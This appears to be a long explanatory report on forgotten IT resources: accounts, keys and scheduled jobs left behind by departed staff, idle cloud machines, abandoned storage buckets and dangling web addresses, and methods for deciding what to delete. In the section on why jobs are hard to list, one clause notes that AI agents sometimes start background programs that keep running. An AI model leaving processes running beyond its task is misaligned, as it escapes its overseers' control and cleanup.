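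*DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that auditors found more than 100 other unauthorized paths to administrator permissions, and that the agency had failed to promptly disable 20% of the employee accounts they sampled. An ordinary login left open after someone leaves usually gives only the access that person had for their job. Because of the unauthorized paths, any such login on CBP's network would have given its holder an administrator's powers for as long as it stayed open.

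Nothing in these reports on the audit suggests that the service account had lost its owner or that anyone misused it. CBP blamed human error and its inability to track changes in access accurately over time. Once it knew about the problem, it quickly revoked the excess permissions it had identified and scanned for similar mistakes, finding none, FedScoop reports. The fix took months at most, which suggests that the problem was harder to notice than to fix. The inspector general had already found inadequately secured service accounts elsewhere in the department, at USCIS, FEMA and ICE, HSToday reports.

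### Break-ins through old accounts

Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Midnight Blizzard, a state-backed group, had attacked it. According to Aembit, a second-hand source, the group got in by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an old account in a test environment. From there, the attackers used an old OAuth application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The age of the account and the application doesn't prove that either had no owner. A test account seems like a low priority for review, and this one mattered only because the application connected it to corporate systems.

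The intrusion at Cloudflare in November 2023 is better documented and more instructive, because the company knew that thieves might have the credentials. The previous month, attackers had broken into Okta, which handles logins for other businesses, and taken its customers' credentials. Cloudflare admits in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it failed to rotate one access token and three service account credentials afterwards. An intruder used those four to enter its Atlassian server, where staff kept internal documentation, and tried without success to reach a data centre in São Paulo that wasn't yet in use. Cloudflare cut off all the intruder's access on November 24.

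Cloudflare did not rotate the four credentials because it mistakenly believed they were unused, according to a statement from its executives quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. That was a poor reason to leave them alone, because cancelling unused credentials breaks nothing. Since these turned out to be in use, cancelling them would have stopped a program from working, and somebody would have found out why. The mistake fits a habit of treating rotation as maintenance for things that matter, when a stolen key is equally useful to a thief whether or not the company still needs it.

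Aembit says that Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials after the Okta theft and missed only these. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, Cloudflare missed no more than 0.2%, while USCIS and ICE missed about one in seven of their departed staff's accounts. An intruder still got in with the credentials Cloudflare missed. Cloudflare then replaced every credential in its live systems, more than 5,000 in all, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the attacker, according to Security Affairs' *Cloudflare breached on Thanksgiving Day, but the attack was promptly contained*.

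## Scheduled jobs that run on after their author has gone

Before anyone can safely cancel the key in Ruth's nightly job, they have to find the job and work out what it does. They also need to know whether it will keep running without her, which depends on the account it runs under and how the company closes that account.

### How cron runs a job

Cron is a program that runs constantly in the background on Ruth's rented machine. According to *cron(8)*, the manual for a common version (Vixie, Mašláňová, Dean and colleagues, 2013), cron loads the users' tables from one directory, where each file is named after an account on the machine. Every minute it checks all the tables and starts any command that is due. Ruth's line begins with `0 2 * * *`, which means minute 0 of hour 2, on any day of the month, in any month and on any day of the week. The command comes after that.

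The command runs with the permissions of the account that owns the table. Ruth's job therefore runs as Ruth on the machine, but it uses the service account's key to reach the company's storage. In system-wide tables, each line specifies the account to use, so an administrator can schedule a job under any account.

If the command prints anything, cron emails the output to the table's owner, or to another address if the table gives one. This happens whether or not the job worked. People learn to ignore the email from a job that prints "done" every night. If a job fails without printing anything, cron sends no email. On a machine with no mail program, the output goes to the system log.

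### What closing the account does to the job

Disabling Ruth's login in the staff directory may not affect the rented machine, which can keep its own list of accounts. If it does, an administrator has to close her account there too, and what happens to the job depends on how they close it.

One method is to lock her password. *usermod(8)*, the manual for the locking command, warns that this blocks only access with a password. To lock the whole account, the administrator must also set an expiry date in the past. Cron doesn't use a password to start jobs, so her jobs normally keep running after the lock. According to a user in the forum discussion *Cron jobs not executing with root user*, Fedora, a version of Linux, locks the main administrator's account by default, and that account's scheduled tasks still run.

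An expired password can instead stop a job from running. On many Linux systems, cron checks each account through PAM, a shared set of rules about who may use the machine, and an account with an expired password can fail that check. Red Hat's *How to allow cron to run if user password is expired* describes jobs that stopped for this reason. The account in the log in Red Hat's *Why aren't my scheduled cron jobs running?* is "syslog2dba", which looks like a service account, so password expiry rules meant for people can also stop programs.

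Locking a leaver's password may therefore leave her jobs running until the password expires. If the company requires a new password every 90 days, the sales report will stop within 90 days of Ruth leaving, and after about six weeks on average. By then, few people will connect the failure with her departure.

Deleting the account stops the job but may not remove it. According to *userdel(8)*, the deletion command's manual, the command removes a user's scheduled jobs only if an administrator has set up a separate script to do so, and it doesn't check whether the script worked. Without a working script, Ruth's table of jobs stays on the disk. Cron won't run it while her account doesn't exist, but cron matches tables to accounts by name, so it could start running the old jobs again if a new employee gets the same login name.

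Some versions of cron write "ORPHAN" in the log when they find a table without a matching account. The label can be wrong, so deleting every table that has it could delete the jobs of current staff. Red Hat's bug report *Adoptions at the crontab orphanage needed* describes a machine that got its accounts from a directory server. A user named Oliver changed his table while the server was unreachable, and cron labelled the table an orphan and ignored it until someone edited it again or restarted cron. A participant in a discussion of the same problem on the bug-tracking site Launchpad explains that cron gets the same answer whether an account is missing or the server is unreachable. Mraz (2014), in *File cronie-1.4.11-check_user_existence.patch of Package cronie.9097*, changed one version of cron to look up the account each time a job is due, so a job can resume once the server is back.

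Barring Ruth from using cron wouldn't stop her job either. cPanel's *How to deny user(s) from using cron* warns that jobs a user has already set up continue to run.

### Two opposite failures

An administrator can move the report to a service account or a shared account, such as "reports", so that it keeps running after Ruth leaves. But it will also keep running after finance no longer wants it. Cron will send the job's output to the "reports" mailbox, which probably nobody opens. If one region's figures go missing, a warning could arrive there every night for a year while finance reads the incomplete report. Sending the output to a team's address works better, as long as the team still exists and someone reads the messages.

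If the job stays under Ruth's own account, it may stop when the company closes the account. Finance will notice a missing report the next morning. But if the job made nightly backups instead, people might not notice it had stopped until they needed a backup.

The quickest fix is to reopen Ruth's account, and a manager who knows about the job may never let anyone close it. People ask for similar exceptions. In Red Hat's *How to allow cron to run for one particular user*, a customer wants one user's jobs to continue after the password expires, while the rule still applies to everyone else. An administrator in the forum thread *Rocky Linux 9.5* has jobs running under an "admin" account whose password must expire every 90 days, and the password can stay expired for weeks because nobody logs in. Neither request involves a departed employee, so they show only that administrators will bend account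 rules to keep a job running.

An auditor's count of open accounts would include both those that everybody forgot and those that a manager kept open so that a scheduled job would keep running. Some of the open accounts in the US government audits may therefore have been left open on purpose. Reminding managers to report departures wouldn't close those accounts, because someone would have to move the jobs first.

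### The same departure on four platforms

Many scheduled jobs now run on online services. GitHub can run a workflow (a list of commands stored with a project's code) at set times. Google Apps Script uses triggers to start small programs that work with spreadsheets and documents. Microsoft Power Automate runs "flows", which staff build by connecting applications, often without writing code.

| Platform | Whose identity the job uses | Does it keep running? | Who is told | How a new owner takes over |
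|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux cron | The table's owner, or the account named in a system-wide table | Usually, if someone only locks the password; no, if someone deletes the account | The table's owner, or an address set in the table | An administrator moves the line to another account's table |
| GitHub scheduled workflow | The "actor", often the last person to change the schedule | Yes, if the person only leaves the organization; no, if the account is suspended or deleted | The last person to change the schedule | Someone with write access changes the schedule |
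| Google Apps Script trigger | The person who created it | No, once that person can't edit the file, according to one user | The person who created it, by email if a run fails | The new owner creates a new trigger |
| Power Automate flow | The accounts behind its connections to other applications | It may fail if a connection depends on the leaver's account | Administrators can look up flows without an owner | An administrator adds a co-owner, who repairs the connections |

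GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that whether a former employee's scheduled workflow keeps running depends on the status of their account, not their membership of the organization. Many programmers use their own GitHub accounts at work. The employer can remove such an account from its organization but can't close it, so the workflow keeps running in the former employee's name. GitHub sends notifications to whoever last changed the schedule. If the employer manages the accounts itself, closing the former employee's account stops the workflow.

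GitHub's rule appears to have changed. In the 2024 discussion *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, a user whose company was moving to GitHub expected to have one or two thousand code repositories with nightly workflows. They understood from the documentation that a workflow would stop when the last person to set its schedule left the organization, and asked who would be notified. An administrator who still relies on that rule would assume that a departed colleague's jobs have stopped when they could still be running.

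In public repositories, GitHub also turns off scheduled workflows after 60 days without repository activity. This works even if nobody notices that the author has left, but it can stop a useful job in a finished project or leave a useless one running in a busy project. The rule doesn't cover private repositories, where companies usually keep their own code.

Apps Script ties a job more closely to one person. Triggers that a user sets up always run under that user's account, according to *simple installable triggers*, a copy of Google's documentation. In *Create installable triggers for other user*, Sen (2023) describes writing a script for a spreadsheet that Sen had only temporary permission to edit. The trigger stopped when that permission ended, although Sen still worked at the organization. Sen wanted to create the trigger in a colleague's name instead. Google requires a user to authorize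 a script before it can read their private data, so changing the owner's name is not enough to hand over the job.

Power Automate gives administrators more help in finding orphaned jobs. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* includes a script that lists flows with no valid owner. The script covers one environment (a separate workspace within the company's Power Automate system) at a time. It counts an owner as valid if the person's account still exists in the staff directory, even if the account is disabled. If a company disables a leaver's account on the last day and deletes it months later, the script will miss the leaver's flows until then, even if the flows' connections have already failed. The script also relies on software that Microsoft deprecated in March 2024 and promised to keep working only until March 2025.

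azurecurve's blog post on Microsoft's plans, *New Functionality In Microsoft Power Automate 2024 Wave 2* (2024), says a preview due in January 2025 would show administrators each orphaned flow's last owner and the number of days since it last ran. A flow that hasn't run for a year is more likely to be idle than one that ran yesterday, which may still be useful. The administrator could then give each flow a new owner or turn it off, and could easily turn it back on if someone complains.

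Finding a new owner doesn't always repair the flow. Microsoft's *How to manage orphan flows when the owner leaves the organization* notes that the flow's connections may stop working with the leaver's identity, and that a co-owner can fix them. The original owner is simple to replace only if the flow is in a "solution", a package of related applications and flows. Otherwise, the new owner has to export the flow and import it again, according to Microsoft's *Change owner of a solution flow*.

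### A program that watched its author's account

When closing an account breaks a job, it is usually an accident, but Davis Lu wrote a program to do damage when his employer closed his account. Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cites a Cleveland.com report that identifies the company as Eaton, which makes power management equipment. After a reorganization in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, Lu began to sabotage those systems.

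The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* reports that by August 4, 2019, Davis Lu had planted code that crashed his employer's servers by starting new tasks without ending old ones. He also deleted colleagues' profile files. He planted a kill switch too, named "IsDLEnabledinAD", that would lock out everyone else if his account was no longer enabled in the company's Active Directory.

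On September 9, 2019, Eaton put Lu on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. The code ran automatically and affected thousands of users around the world. His actions cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

The case shows that removing an account can itself trigger damage, though not how often anyone sets such a trap. Keeping Lu's account open would have been a poor defence because he was already crashing servers while it was enabled. An employer still has to cut off a dismissed employee's access at once, as the deletions at Opexus showed, but it should have people ready to restore service if something fails when the account closes.

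Removing a machine can also stop jobs that nobody meant to stop. Vixie and colleagues describe a setting that lets several machines share one directory of users' job tables. A file names the one machine that runs the jobs. If an administrator retires that machine without changing the file, the jobs stop running, because the other machines ignore them.

### Why jobs are harder to list than accounts

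A company can list most of its staff accounts from one directory, but its scheduled jobs are stored in many places. *CRON(8)*, a manual page from Debian, another version of Linux, describes seven places to look on a single machine: the directory of users' tables, the system-wide table, a directory of extra tables, and four directories for hourly, daily, weekly and monthly jobs. With 200 such machines, someone would have to check 1,400 places, as well as GitHub, Apps Script and Power Automate.

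A list of the files in those places will include many jobs that were added by software packages and have nothing to do with anyone on the staff. It may also include files that never run. Debian ignores files with a dot in their names in the hourly, daily, weekly and monthly directories, so a file called `report.sh` would not run from there. A search for tables in Ruth's name will miss her job if it is in a system-wide table under another account.

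Jobs are also hard to spot because they appear in the list of running programs only while they run. If Ruth's job takes ten minutes each night, someone who checks that list at a random moment has a 0.7% chance of seeing it (10/1,440). The log is more useful because cron on Debian records the start of every job by default. But if the company keeps only three months of logs, a job that runs once a year will usually be missing from them.

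A job can also create more jobs. Its command may add a line to its account's table or start a program that keeps running in the background, as AI agents sometimes do. Deleting the original line stops neither. On GitHub, one workflow can start another when it finishes, and such a chain can have up to three further levels. The later workflows don't need their own schedules, so a search for schedules may find only the first workflow. A later workflow can use stored passwords and keys even if the one that started it couldn't.

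## Finding forgotten servers, storage and web addresses

Ruth's two rented machines are easier to list than her scheduled job because the cloud provider charges the company for each of them. But the charges look much the same, even though one machine makes the sales report and the other has done nothing since the spring. With Ruth gone, the company has to measure what each machine does to tell them apart.

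### How software decides that a machine is idle

Idle-detection software samples each machine every few minutes, recording processor load, memory use, network traffic and whether anyone has logged in. It counts readings below a set threshold as no activity. It labels a machine "idle" if the machine stays below that threshold for the whole window, which is the number of days the software looks back.

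AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes its criteria for labeling a rented machine idle: over 14 days, the processor never reaches 5% of its capacity and network traffic stays under 5 megabytes a day. Using the processor's peak instead of its average helps keep machines like the one that makes Ruth's report from being labeled idle. Ten minutes of work a night would barely raise the average, but the processor probably goes well past 5% when it makes the report at two in the morning.

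The rule fails for machines that do their work less than once per window. Suppose a machine makes a backup on one day a year, after the accounts close. A 14-day window that ends on a random date has about a 4% chance of including that day (14/365), so the machine will nearly always look unused. Customers can pay AWS to extend the window to 93 days, but that raises the chance only to about 25%. A window of more than a year would include the backup, but the company would pay a year's rent on every abandoned machine before noticing it.

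AWS (2026) announced in June that it would look for six more kinds of idle resource and let customers choose the period of activity to check. Choosing a suitable period helps with a yearly backup only if somebody remembers that the backup exists. For one kind of database table, AWS treats 14 days without reads or writes as idle, but still advises customers to verify that the table is unused.

A machine that nobody needs can also appear to be in use. Companies often install a small program on each machine that reports its health to a central monitoring system. If that program sends 5 kilobytes a minute, it sends 7.2 megabytes a day, which is enough to keep the machine off the idle list even if it does nothing else. A weekly virus scan can have the same effect by pushing processor use above 5%.

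Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, warn that processor and memory readings alone can't establish that a server is unused. They recommend checking whether users or other systems send it any work. This would find the machine that only reports its own health, but it could also mistake the one that makes Ruth's report for an unused server, because cron starts that job and nobody sends the machine work. To avoid this, the company would also need a list of its scheduled jobs.

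### The best historical count of idle servers

Jonathan Koomey, a researcher at Stanford University, and Jon Taylor, of the consultancy Anthesis, measured idle servers using activity data from TSO Logic, a company that sold efficiency software for data centres. Their first study covered nearly 4,000 physical servers that TSO Logic's North American customers ran at five facilities in 2014. It found that 30% were "comatose", meaning they had done no useful work for six months or more. The study left out servers still waiting to go into service.

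The follow-up, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), added seven facilities with data from 2015 and explained the method. The software took readings every five minutes, merged them into 15-minute intervals and marked each interval active or inactive. A server counted as active if it was active in at least 5% of the intervals, "idle" if it was active in fewer, and comatose if it was active in none. Ruth's report machine, which works for ten minutes a night, is active in one interval out of 96, or about 1%, so it would have counted as idle rather than comatose. The comatose group is therefore the better measure of servers that do nothing useful.

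| Sample | Year of data | Size | Comatose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five facilities | 2014 | Nearly 4,000 physical servers | 30% |
| Seven new facilities | 2015 | Roughly 12,000 to 13,000 physical servers | 23% |
| Both groups together | 2014 and 2015 | More than 16,000 physical servers | 25% |
| Virtual machines | 2015 | 32,000 virtual machines | About 30% |

The 25% is an adjusted figure. By 2015, the facilities in the first study had seen their results and removed many of their comatose servers. If Koomey and Taylor had used 2015 data for every facility, the share would have been about 20%. They sensibly used the older data for the first group, because they wanted to estimate the share in companies that had done nothing about comatose servers.

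The figure for virtual machines matters more to someone like Ruth, who rents them. The share of comatose virtual machines was no lower than that of physical servers, although many people in the industry had expected virtual machines to fix the waste because several can share one physical computer. The share may be higher at companies that had taken no action, since the sample included facilities that had already cleaned up their physical servers. But these virtual machines ran in the companies' own data centres, and a company that gets a monthly bill for each rented machine may notice an idle one sooner.

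Four of the first five facilities let the researchers use their data again in 2015. Their share of comatose servers had fallen from 34% to 8% in a year, which Koomey and Taylor attribute to managers seeing the figures and acting on them. Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week* quotes a summary that gives the fall as 30% to 8%, but 30% was the figure for all five facilities.

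The missing facility doesn't explain the fall. It had about 1,000 servers, and the published percentages imply that around 18% of them were comatose in 2014 ((0.30 × 4,000 − 0.34 × 3,000) / 1,000). That was lower than the average of the other four, so leaving it out raised the starting figure from 30% to 34%. Some of the four added servers during the year, which would also lower the percentage, but together they would have had to more than quadruple in size to get from 34% to 8% without removing anything. The fall is probably real, though it may overstate how well the method works if the fifth facility withheld its data because it had done little.

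### How far the server figures can be trusted

All the data came from customers of one software vendor. Companies that buy software to measure waste may have more of it than others, or they may be more careful, so the direction of the bias isn't clear. Servers at one facility also have the same managers and are run the same way, so the study is closer to 12 observations than to 16,000. Koomey and Taylor, who did the work in their own time without outside funding, urge caution until larger samples exist.

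Koomey and Taylor also write that the six-month period contained 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, but that many intervals make only 60 days. Six months would contain about 17,500. If the software looked at only 60 days, some of the servers counted as comatose may have been doing a job once a quarter, in which case the true share of useless servers would be lower. However, 5,760 intervals of 45 minutes would make 180 days, so the mistake may be in the description rather than the measurement.

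"No activity" can't be taken quite literally either, because a server that is switched on always uses some memory and processor time. The software must therefore ignore some background activity, but Koomey and Taylor don't say how much. A higher allowance would flag as inactive more machines that only report their own health, but also more that do a little useful work.

Their first paper estimated 10 million comatose servers worldwide by applying the 30% to a 2012 count of all servers. A sample of five facilities in North America can't support a worldwide estimate. The paper cites the same share from the data centre organization Uptime Institute and the consultancy McKinsey, but both had said "up to" 30%, which is a maximum, not an average.

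Finally, the studies measured activity, not ownership. Koomey and Taylor sometimes call comatose servers "orphaned", but some may have had an owner who meant to get back to them. The studies do support the claim that in companies that didn't look for idle servers, between a fifth and a third of all servers were probably doing nothing.

### What companies now say they waste

The most widely quoted recent figure measures wasted spending, not the number of machines. Flexera (2026), which sells software for managing technology costs, reported in March that companies waste 29% of their spending on cloud services. It surveyed more than 750 people who use cloud services or make decisions about them. According to TechInformed's *AI workloads drive estimated cloud waste to 29%*, 62% of them were in the United States, and the figure is their own estimate of how much spending was avoidable or produced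 nothing useful. It covers rented machines and storage, and ready-made platforms for running programs.

Survey estimates like this are weaker evidence than an activity log. A log records what each machine did, and a second person can check it. A survey respondent has to estimate the value of thousands of items, most of which somebody else rented. Koomey and Taylor found that many companies didn't even know how many servers they had, and without that number a respondent can hardly know what share is useless. Respondents may also skew their answers, for example to justify hiring more cost-control staff or to avoid looking careless.

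Flexera's figure also includes much more than idle machines. It counts money wasted on busy machines, such as when a company rents one twice as large as it needs or misses a discount. So Flexera's 29% of spending and Koomey and Taylor's 30% of virtual machines are similar only by coincidence, and neither figure confirms the other.

Flexera blames AI for what it calls the first rise in waste in five years. The rise is two percentage points, from 27% in Flexera's *2025 State of the Cloud Report* (2025) to 29% in the 2026 survey, and both figures are averages of people's guesses. Flexera's *Cloud cost management isn’t just about cutting waste* gives an estimate of 30% for 2021, so the share that people believe they waste has barely changed since then, while the bills have grown. In the 2026 survey, 76% of large enterprises spent more than 5 million dollars a month on cloud services. If 29% is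 right, each of them wastes at least 1.45 million dollars a month.

### Deleted storage that programs still ask for

Idle detection can only find things that still exist. When someone deletes a storage bucket, it disappears from the bill and from every list of idle resources, but web pages and programs may still contain its name.

By default, no two customers of Amazon's storage service can have buckets with the same name. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* warns that once a customer deletes a bucket, anyone else can create a new one with the same name and may receive requests meant for the old one. The programs sending those requests identify the bucket only by its name, so they don't detect the change of owner.

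In a study it began in November 2024 and published in February 2025, watchTowr took over about 150 buckets this way and received more than 8 million requests. The study cost $420.85, or less than three dollars per bucket, including logging the requests, according to SANS NewsBites' *Abandoned AWS S3 Buckets Threaten Supply Chain* (2025).

Some of the requests came long after the owners had stopped using the buckets. The makers of Emscripten, a tool for programmers, removed one bucket from their instructions in March 2015, and nine years later computers were still requesting the installer from it. Nobody outside Amazon knows when the makers deleted the bucket, so a stranger may have had less than nine years to claim it. Another bucket held updates for Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021. Computers at almost 3,000 internet addresses were still requesting files from it, mostly because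 copies of the program kept checking for new versions.

A malicious file would not always have worked. Many Linux machines requested antivirus updates from one bucket, but the standard Linux update tools check a digital signature and would have rejected a forgery. More than a million other requests were for files that tell a computer which components to use when it builds software, and programs seldom check signatures on those files. A stranger who controlled them could have put hostile code into the finished software, and so onto its users' computers.

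The former owner of a bucket often can't fix these references, because they are in other people's documents and code. For example, a 2012 security notice on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sent readers to one of the buckets for a software fix. The company that deleted the bucket couldn't edit that page, but the agency removed the link when watchTowr told it. Amazon solved the problem for nearly all of the 150 buckets by taking them over and making their names unavailable.

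Since March 2026 AWS has also offered bucket names that include the customer's account number, which no other customer can register. Customers have to request such a name, and they can't rename an existing bucket. For old buckets, AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* suggests waiting until requests fall to zero and then keeping the bucket for another 14 days. That period is too short to reveal a program that sends requests only once a year. The safest course, according to the same guide, is to keep the empty bucket indefinitely so that nobody else can take the name. An idle detector would flag such a bucket, so whoever keeps one has to record why.

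### How often strangers take over abandoned names

watchTowr showed what a stranger could do with an abandoned name. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, looked for strangers who had actually done it. They studied dangling records, the leftover directory entries that still point to something its owner has given up.

The researchers collected the web addresses of governments, universities, large companies and popular sites, and kept those that pointed to cloud services. They started with 1.5 million addresses in January 2020 and were monitoring 3.1 million three years later. Every week they downloaded each site's front page and compared it with earlier copies. Most changes are harmless, so they looked for the same suspicious change on unrelated sites, such as thousands of new pages about gambling. They checked samples by hand and notified more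 than 300 organizations, which confirmed the hijacks.

The researchers found 20,904 hijacks, equal to about 0.7% of the addresses they ended up watching. Most of those addresses presumably pointed to services still in use, so the risk for a dangling record must be higher. The method recognized only hijackers whose pages resembled others the researchers had seen, so the true number is probably larger.

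Even a 0.7% rate affects many large organizations because each has so many addresses. Hijackers had used at least one address at 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. If each address independently had a 0.7% chance of being hijacked, a company with only about 55 addresses would have a 31% chance of at least one hijack. More than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days, and some lasted more than a year.

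About 75% of the hijacked pages were there to manipulate search engines. Search engines tend to rank pages higher on an old, trusted address, so hijackers filled the addresses with pages that led to gambling sites, mostly Indonesian ones. The researchers found almost no malicious software, but they found 83 stolen login cookies, small files that keep a browser signed in, linked to three of the hijacked addresses.

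The usual hijack in these results looks less dangerous than the attacks that watchTowr described, but Frieß and colleagues examined web pages. A stranger who claimed a bucket and used it only to send bad updates to programs that requested them might have left no web page or directory entry to find. We therefore can't tell from their study how rare that kind of attack is.

Every hijack Frieß and colleagues found involved a service whose name the customer could choose, and 2,227 involved Amazon buckets set up as websites. A stranger can take over such a service's web address by creating a new service with the abandoned name. None of the hijacks involved a bare IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, because cloud providers assign those at random from a large pool. Frieß and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted more than 700,000 web addresses pointing to unused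 cloud IP addresses, but that count is little help in estimating how many a stranger would try to take over.

Someone who rents a cloud machine can accidentally receive traffic meant for a previous tenant. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) describes machines that researchers rented from several cloud providers in April 2025 to record unrequested traffic. Some of that traffic was meant for previous users of the same IP addresses. A company that gives up a machine should therefore remove the DNS records that point to its IP address as well as those that point to its hostname.

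Simple tests can give the wrong answer about whether an entry still leads anywhere. Frieß and colleagues tried three on the hijacked addresses, all in the cloud. Of these addresses, 72% answered a ping, a simple signal that asks a computer to reply, 93% accepted a connection to the web server, and 89% returned a response to a request for the website itself. Many computers ignore pings, so the first test misses some working sites. One web server can host thousands of sites and will accept a connection after a particular site has gone, so the second test counts some dead sites as working.

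## Deciding what is safe to delete

Activity readings can show that Ruth's second machine has been idle since the spring, but not whether anyone will need it next month. Administrators usually have to decide without knowing, and they usually leave the machine running, which is often the right choice if they can't undo a deletion.

### When deletion pays

Let p be the chance that someone still needs an item, L the loss if the company removes it wrongly, and K the cost of keeping it. Deletion costs L if someone needed the item and saves K if nobody did, so it pays only when

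p × L < (1 − p) × K

or, rearranged, when p is below K / (K + L).

Suppose a machine costs 50 dollars a month and would otherwise run for another 24 months, so K is 1,200 dollars. If wrongly deleting it would cost 100,000 dollars, the company should delete it only if p, the probability that someone needs it, is below about 1.2% (1,200 / 101,200). If an administrator is 98% sure that nobody needs the machine, p is 2%, so the administrator should keep it.

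Now suppose she switches the machine off first and can restore it for 500 dollars if anyone complains. L falls to 500 dollars, and the limit rises to about 71% (1,200 / 1,700). She has learned nothing new about the machine, but it is now worth switching off even if someone probably still needs it.

That limit assumes that restoring always works. If one restore in 20 failed and cost the full 100,000 dollars, the average loss would be 5,475 dollars and the limit would drop to 18%. K can also be larger than the rent, because an abandoned machine may give an intruder a way in. A 1% chance of a 500,000-dollar break-in over the two years would add 5,000 dollars to K.

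| Situation | K | L | Remove if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | $1,200 | $100,000 | 1.2% |
| Delete at once, counting the risk of a break-in | $6,200 | $100,000 | 5.8% |
| Switch off first, restoring always works | $1,200 | $500 | 71% |
| Switch off first, restoring fails one time in 20 | $1,200 | $5,475 | 18% |

A forgotten key costs nothing to store, so its K consists entirely of the risk of misuse, which appears on no bill.

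The administrator's incentives differ from the company's because she takes the blame for a wrong deletion, while the company pays the rent. Her own K is zero, and so is her limit, so in her own interest she should never delete anything that has any chance of being useful. Being able to switch the machine back on reduces L for both her and the company, but with K at zero she still gains nothing by switching it off, so someone has to make cleanup part of her job.

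### From asking the owner to deleting

The easiest way to reduce the doubt is to ask the recorded owner. When Microsoft was preparing to move its servers to the cloud, it found that average processor use was only about 6%, and that some "frozen" machines never rose above 2%. According to *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022), staff looked up the recorded owners of those machines and sometimes agreed with them to retire the machine. Asking doesn't work when the owner has left, as Ruth has, or when the record is out of date. An owner who doesn't pay for the machines also has the administrator's reasons for keeping everything.

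The administrator can instead label the machine with the date she will remove it unless someone objects. She can then go ahead without an answer, but only people who see the label can object. The finance team opens Ruth's report every morning but has never heard of the machine that makes it, so the team's silence would not show that the machine is safe to delete.

Engineers run a "scream test" by turning a machine off and waiting for anyone who still uses it to complain. Microsoft expected its scream test to find a small number of unused machines, but about 15% of all its machines were unused. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* describes an older, gentler version of the test, which used central settings to remove a server's functions gradually until its owner responded.

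A scream test can't identify a machine that people need only in an emergency. Nobody will miss a standby server, for example, until the main one fails. Microsoft therefore kept a list of exceptions, such as machines held ready for disaster recovery. The test also works poorly when the users are outside the company and don't know whom to complain to, like the people whose computers kept requesting files from the buckets watchTowr took over.

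The test can also end too soon. Microsoft's *Best practices when decommissioning Exchange 2010*, a guide to retiring old mail servers, warns that a small sample of logs may miss programs that send mail only weekly or monthly. A 30-day test would also miss most yearly jobs, as a short activity window does. Waiting costs much less with the machine off, though the disks still cost money, as Microsoft found with its own test labs. If the disk accounts for $5 of the $50 a month, leaving the machine off for 13 months costs $65, and by then any yearly job should have failed.

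Microsoft has since moved 98% of its computing to its own cloud and now calls the scream test "crude". Its *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes tools that identify little-used machines and suggest shrinking them or turning them off. These tools make candidates easier to find, but they have the same limits as any other measure of activity.

Once the wait is over, the administrator can delete the machine and keep a copy of its disk for a while. Similarly, Netflix's newer system for deleting data keeps a journal of what it deletes and allows recovery for 30 days, according to InfoQ (2025). A copy helps only if someone notices the loss before the copy expires. It also has to be stored where the deletion can't reach it, and nobody knows whether it works until they have tried to restore it.

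Even the final deletion can go wrong if its steps happen in the wrong order. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) gives the example of an engineer who deletes a product's data before deleting the code that writes it. The code may then create new data, which someone has to clean up.

### Programs that delete

Netflix was an early user of software that automates these steps. Its Janitor Monkey looked for unused resources in the company's Amazon cloud, and Netflix later released it for anyone to use. Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) explains that each kind of resource had its own rules. For example, the program marked a disk for deletion if the disk had not been attached to a machine for 30 days. It then emailed the owner, usually two days before the deletion. CIO reports that the owner could mark the disk as an exception, delete it at once or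 let the program delete it.

Netflix's engineers said the program had deleted more than 5,000 resources in a year. Two days' notice doesn't help an owner who is away for a week, so much of the protection must have come from rules like the 30-day wait.

Someone may start using a resource again after the program has marked it for deletion. *Swabbie*, the program Netflix built to replace Janitor Monkey, therefore checks every resource a second time just before deleting it. The database company Pinecone has a cleanup program that does the same, and also waits if its information about the system looks out of date. Pinecone does this because, as in the inequality, deleting a live resource does far more harm than keeping a dead one for another round.

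Meta, which owns Facebook, has published the fullest description of such a system. It calls the system SCARF, for Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework, and uses it to clean up after products like Moments, a photo-sharing app that it launched in 2015 and shut down in 2019. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains how SCARF deletes a type of data, such as a table in a database:

1. It searches Meta's code for anything that mentions the data.
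2. It counts how often live systems read the data, ignoring reads by backup software.
3. If it finds no use of either kind, it sends a ticket to the responsible team, but doesn't wait for a reply.
4. After a set time it blocks all reading and writing, so that any program still using the data gets an error.
5. After a further wait it deletes the data. Many of Meta's systems also keep backups for a time.

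The block is a scream test for programs, and an error message is easier to notice than a missing report. The code search also fills the main gap in activity readings, which can miss a job that runs once a year, because the job's code is there all year. Ruth's company could also search its own code for the name of her bucket before deleting the bucket.

The same search also keeps a lot of useless data from being deleted. If a script that an engineer wrote to investigate a fault mentions a table, SCARF will not delete the table, even if nobody ever runs the script again. Someone has to remove the script first, so Meta also uses SCARF to find and delete unused code.

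Two useless things can also make each other look needed. Suppose one of Ruth's jobs writes files to a bucket, and a second job tidies the bucket and reports back to the first. Both look active, though nobody uses the result. An early version of SCARF examined pieces of code one at a time and would have missed such a pair. The later version maps all the links between pieces of code and looks for groups that nothing else uses. According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), this change increased the amount of unused code removed from one of the company's largest collections by nearly 50%.

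Some decisions need a person. If part of a product that Meta has shut down still gets one request a day, an engineer can decide that this is too little to matter and tell SCARF to go ahead with the deletion.

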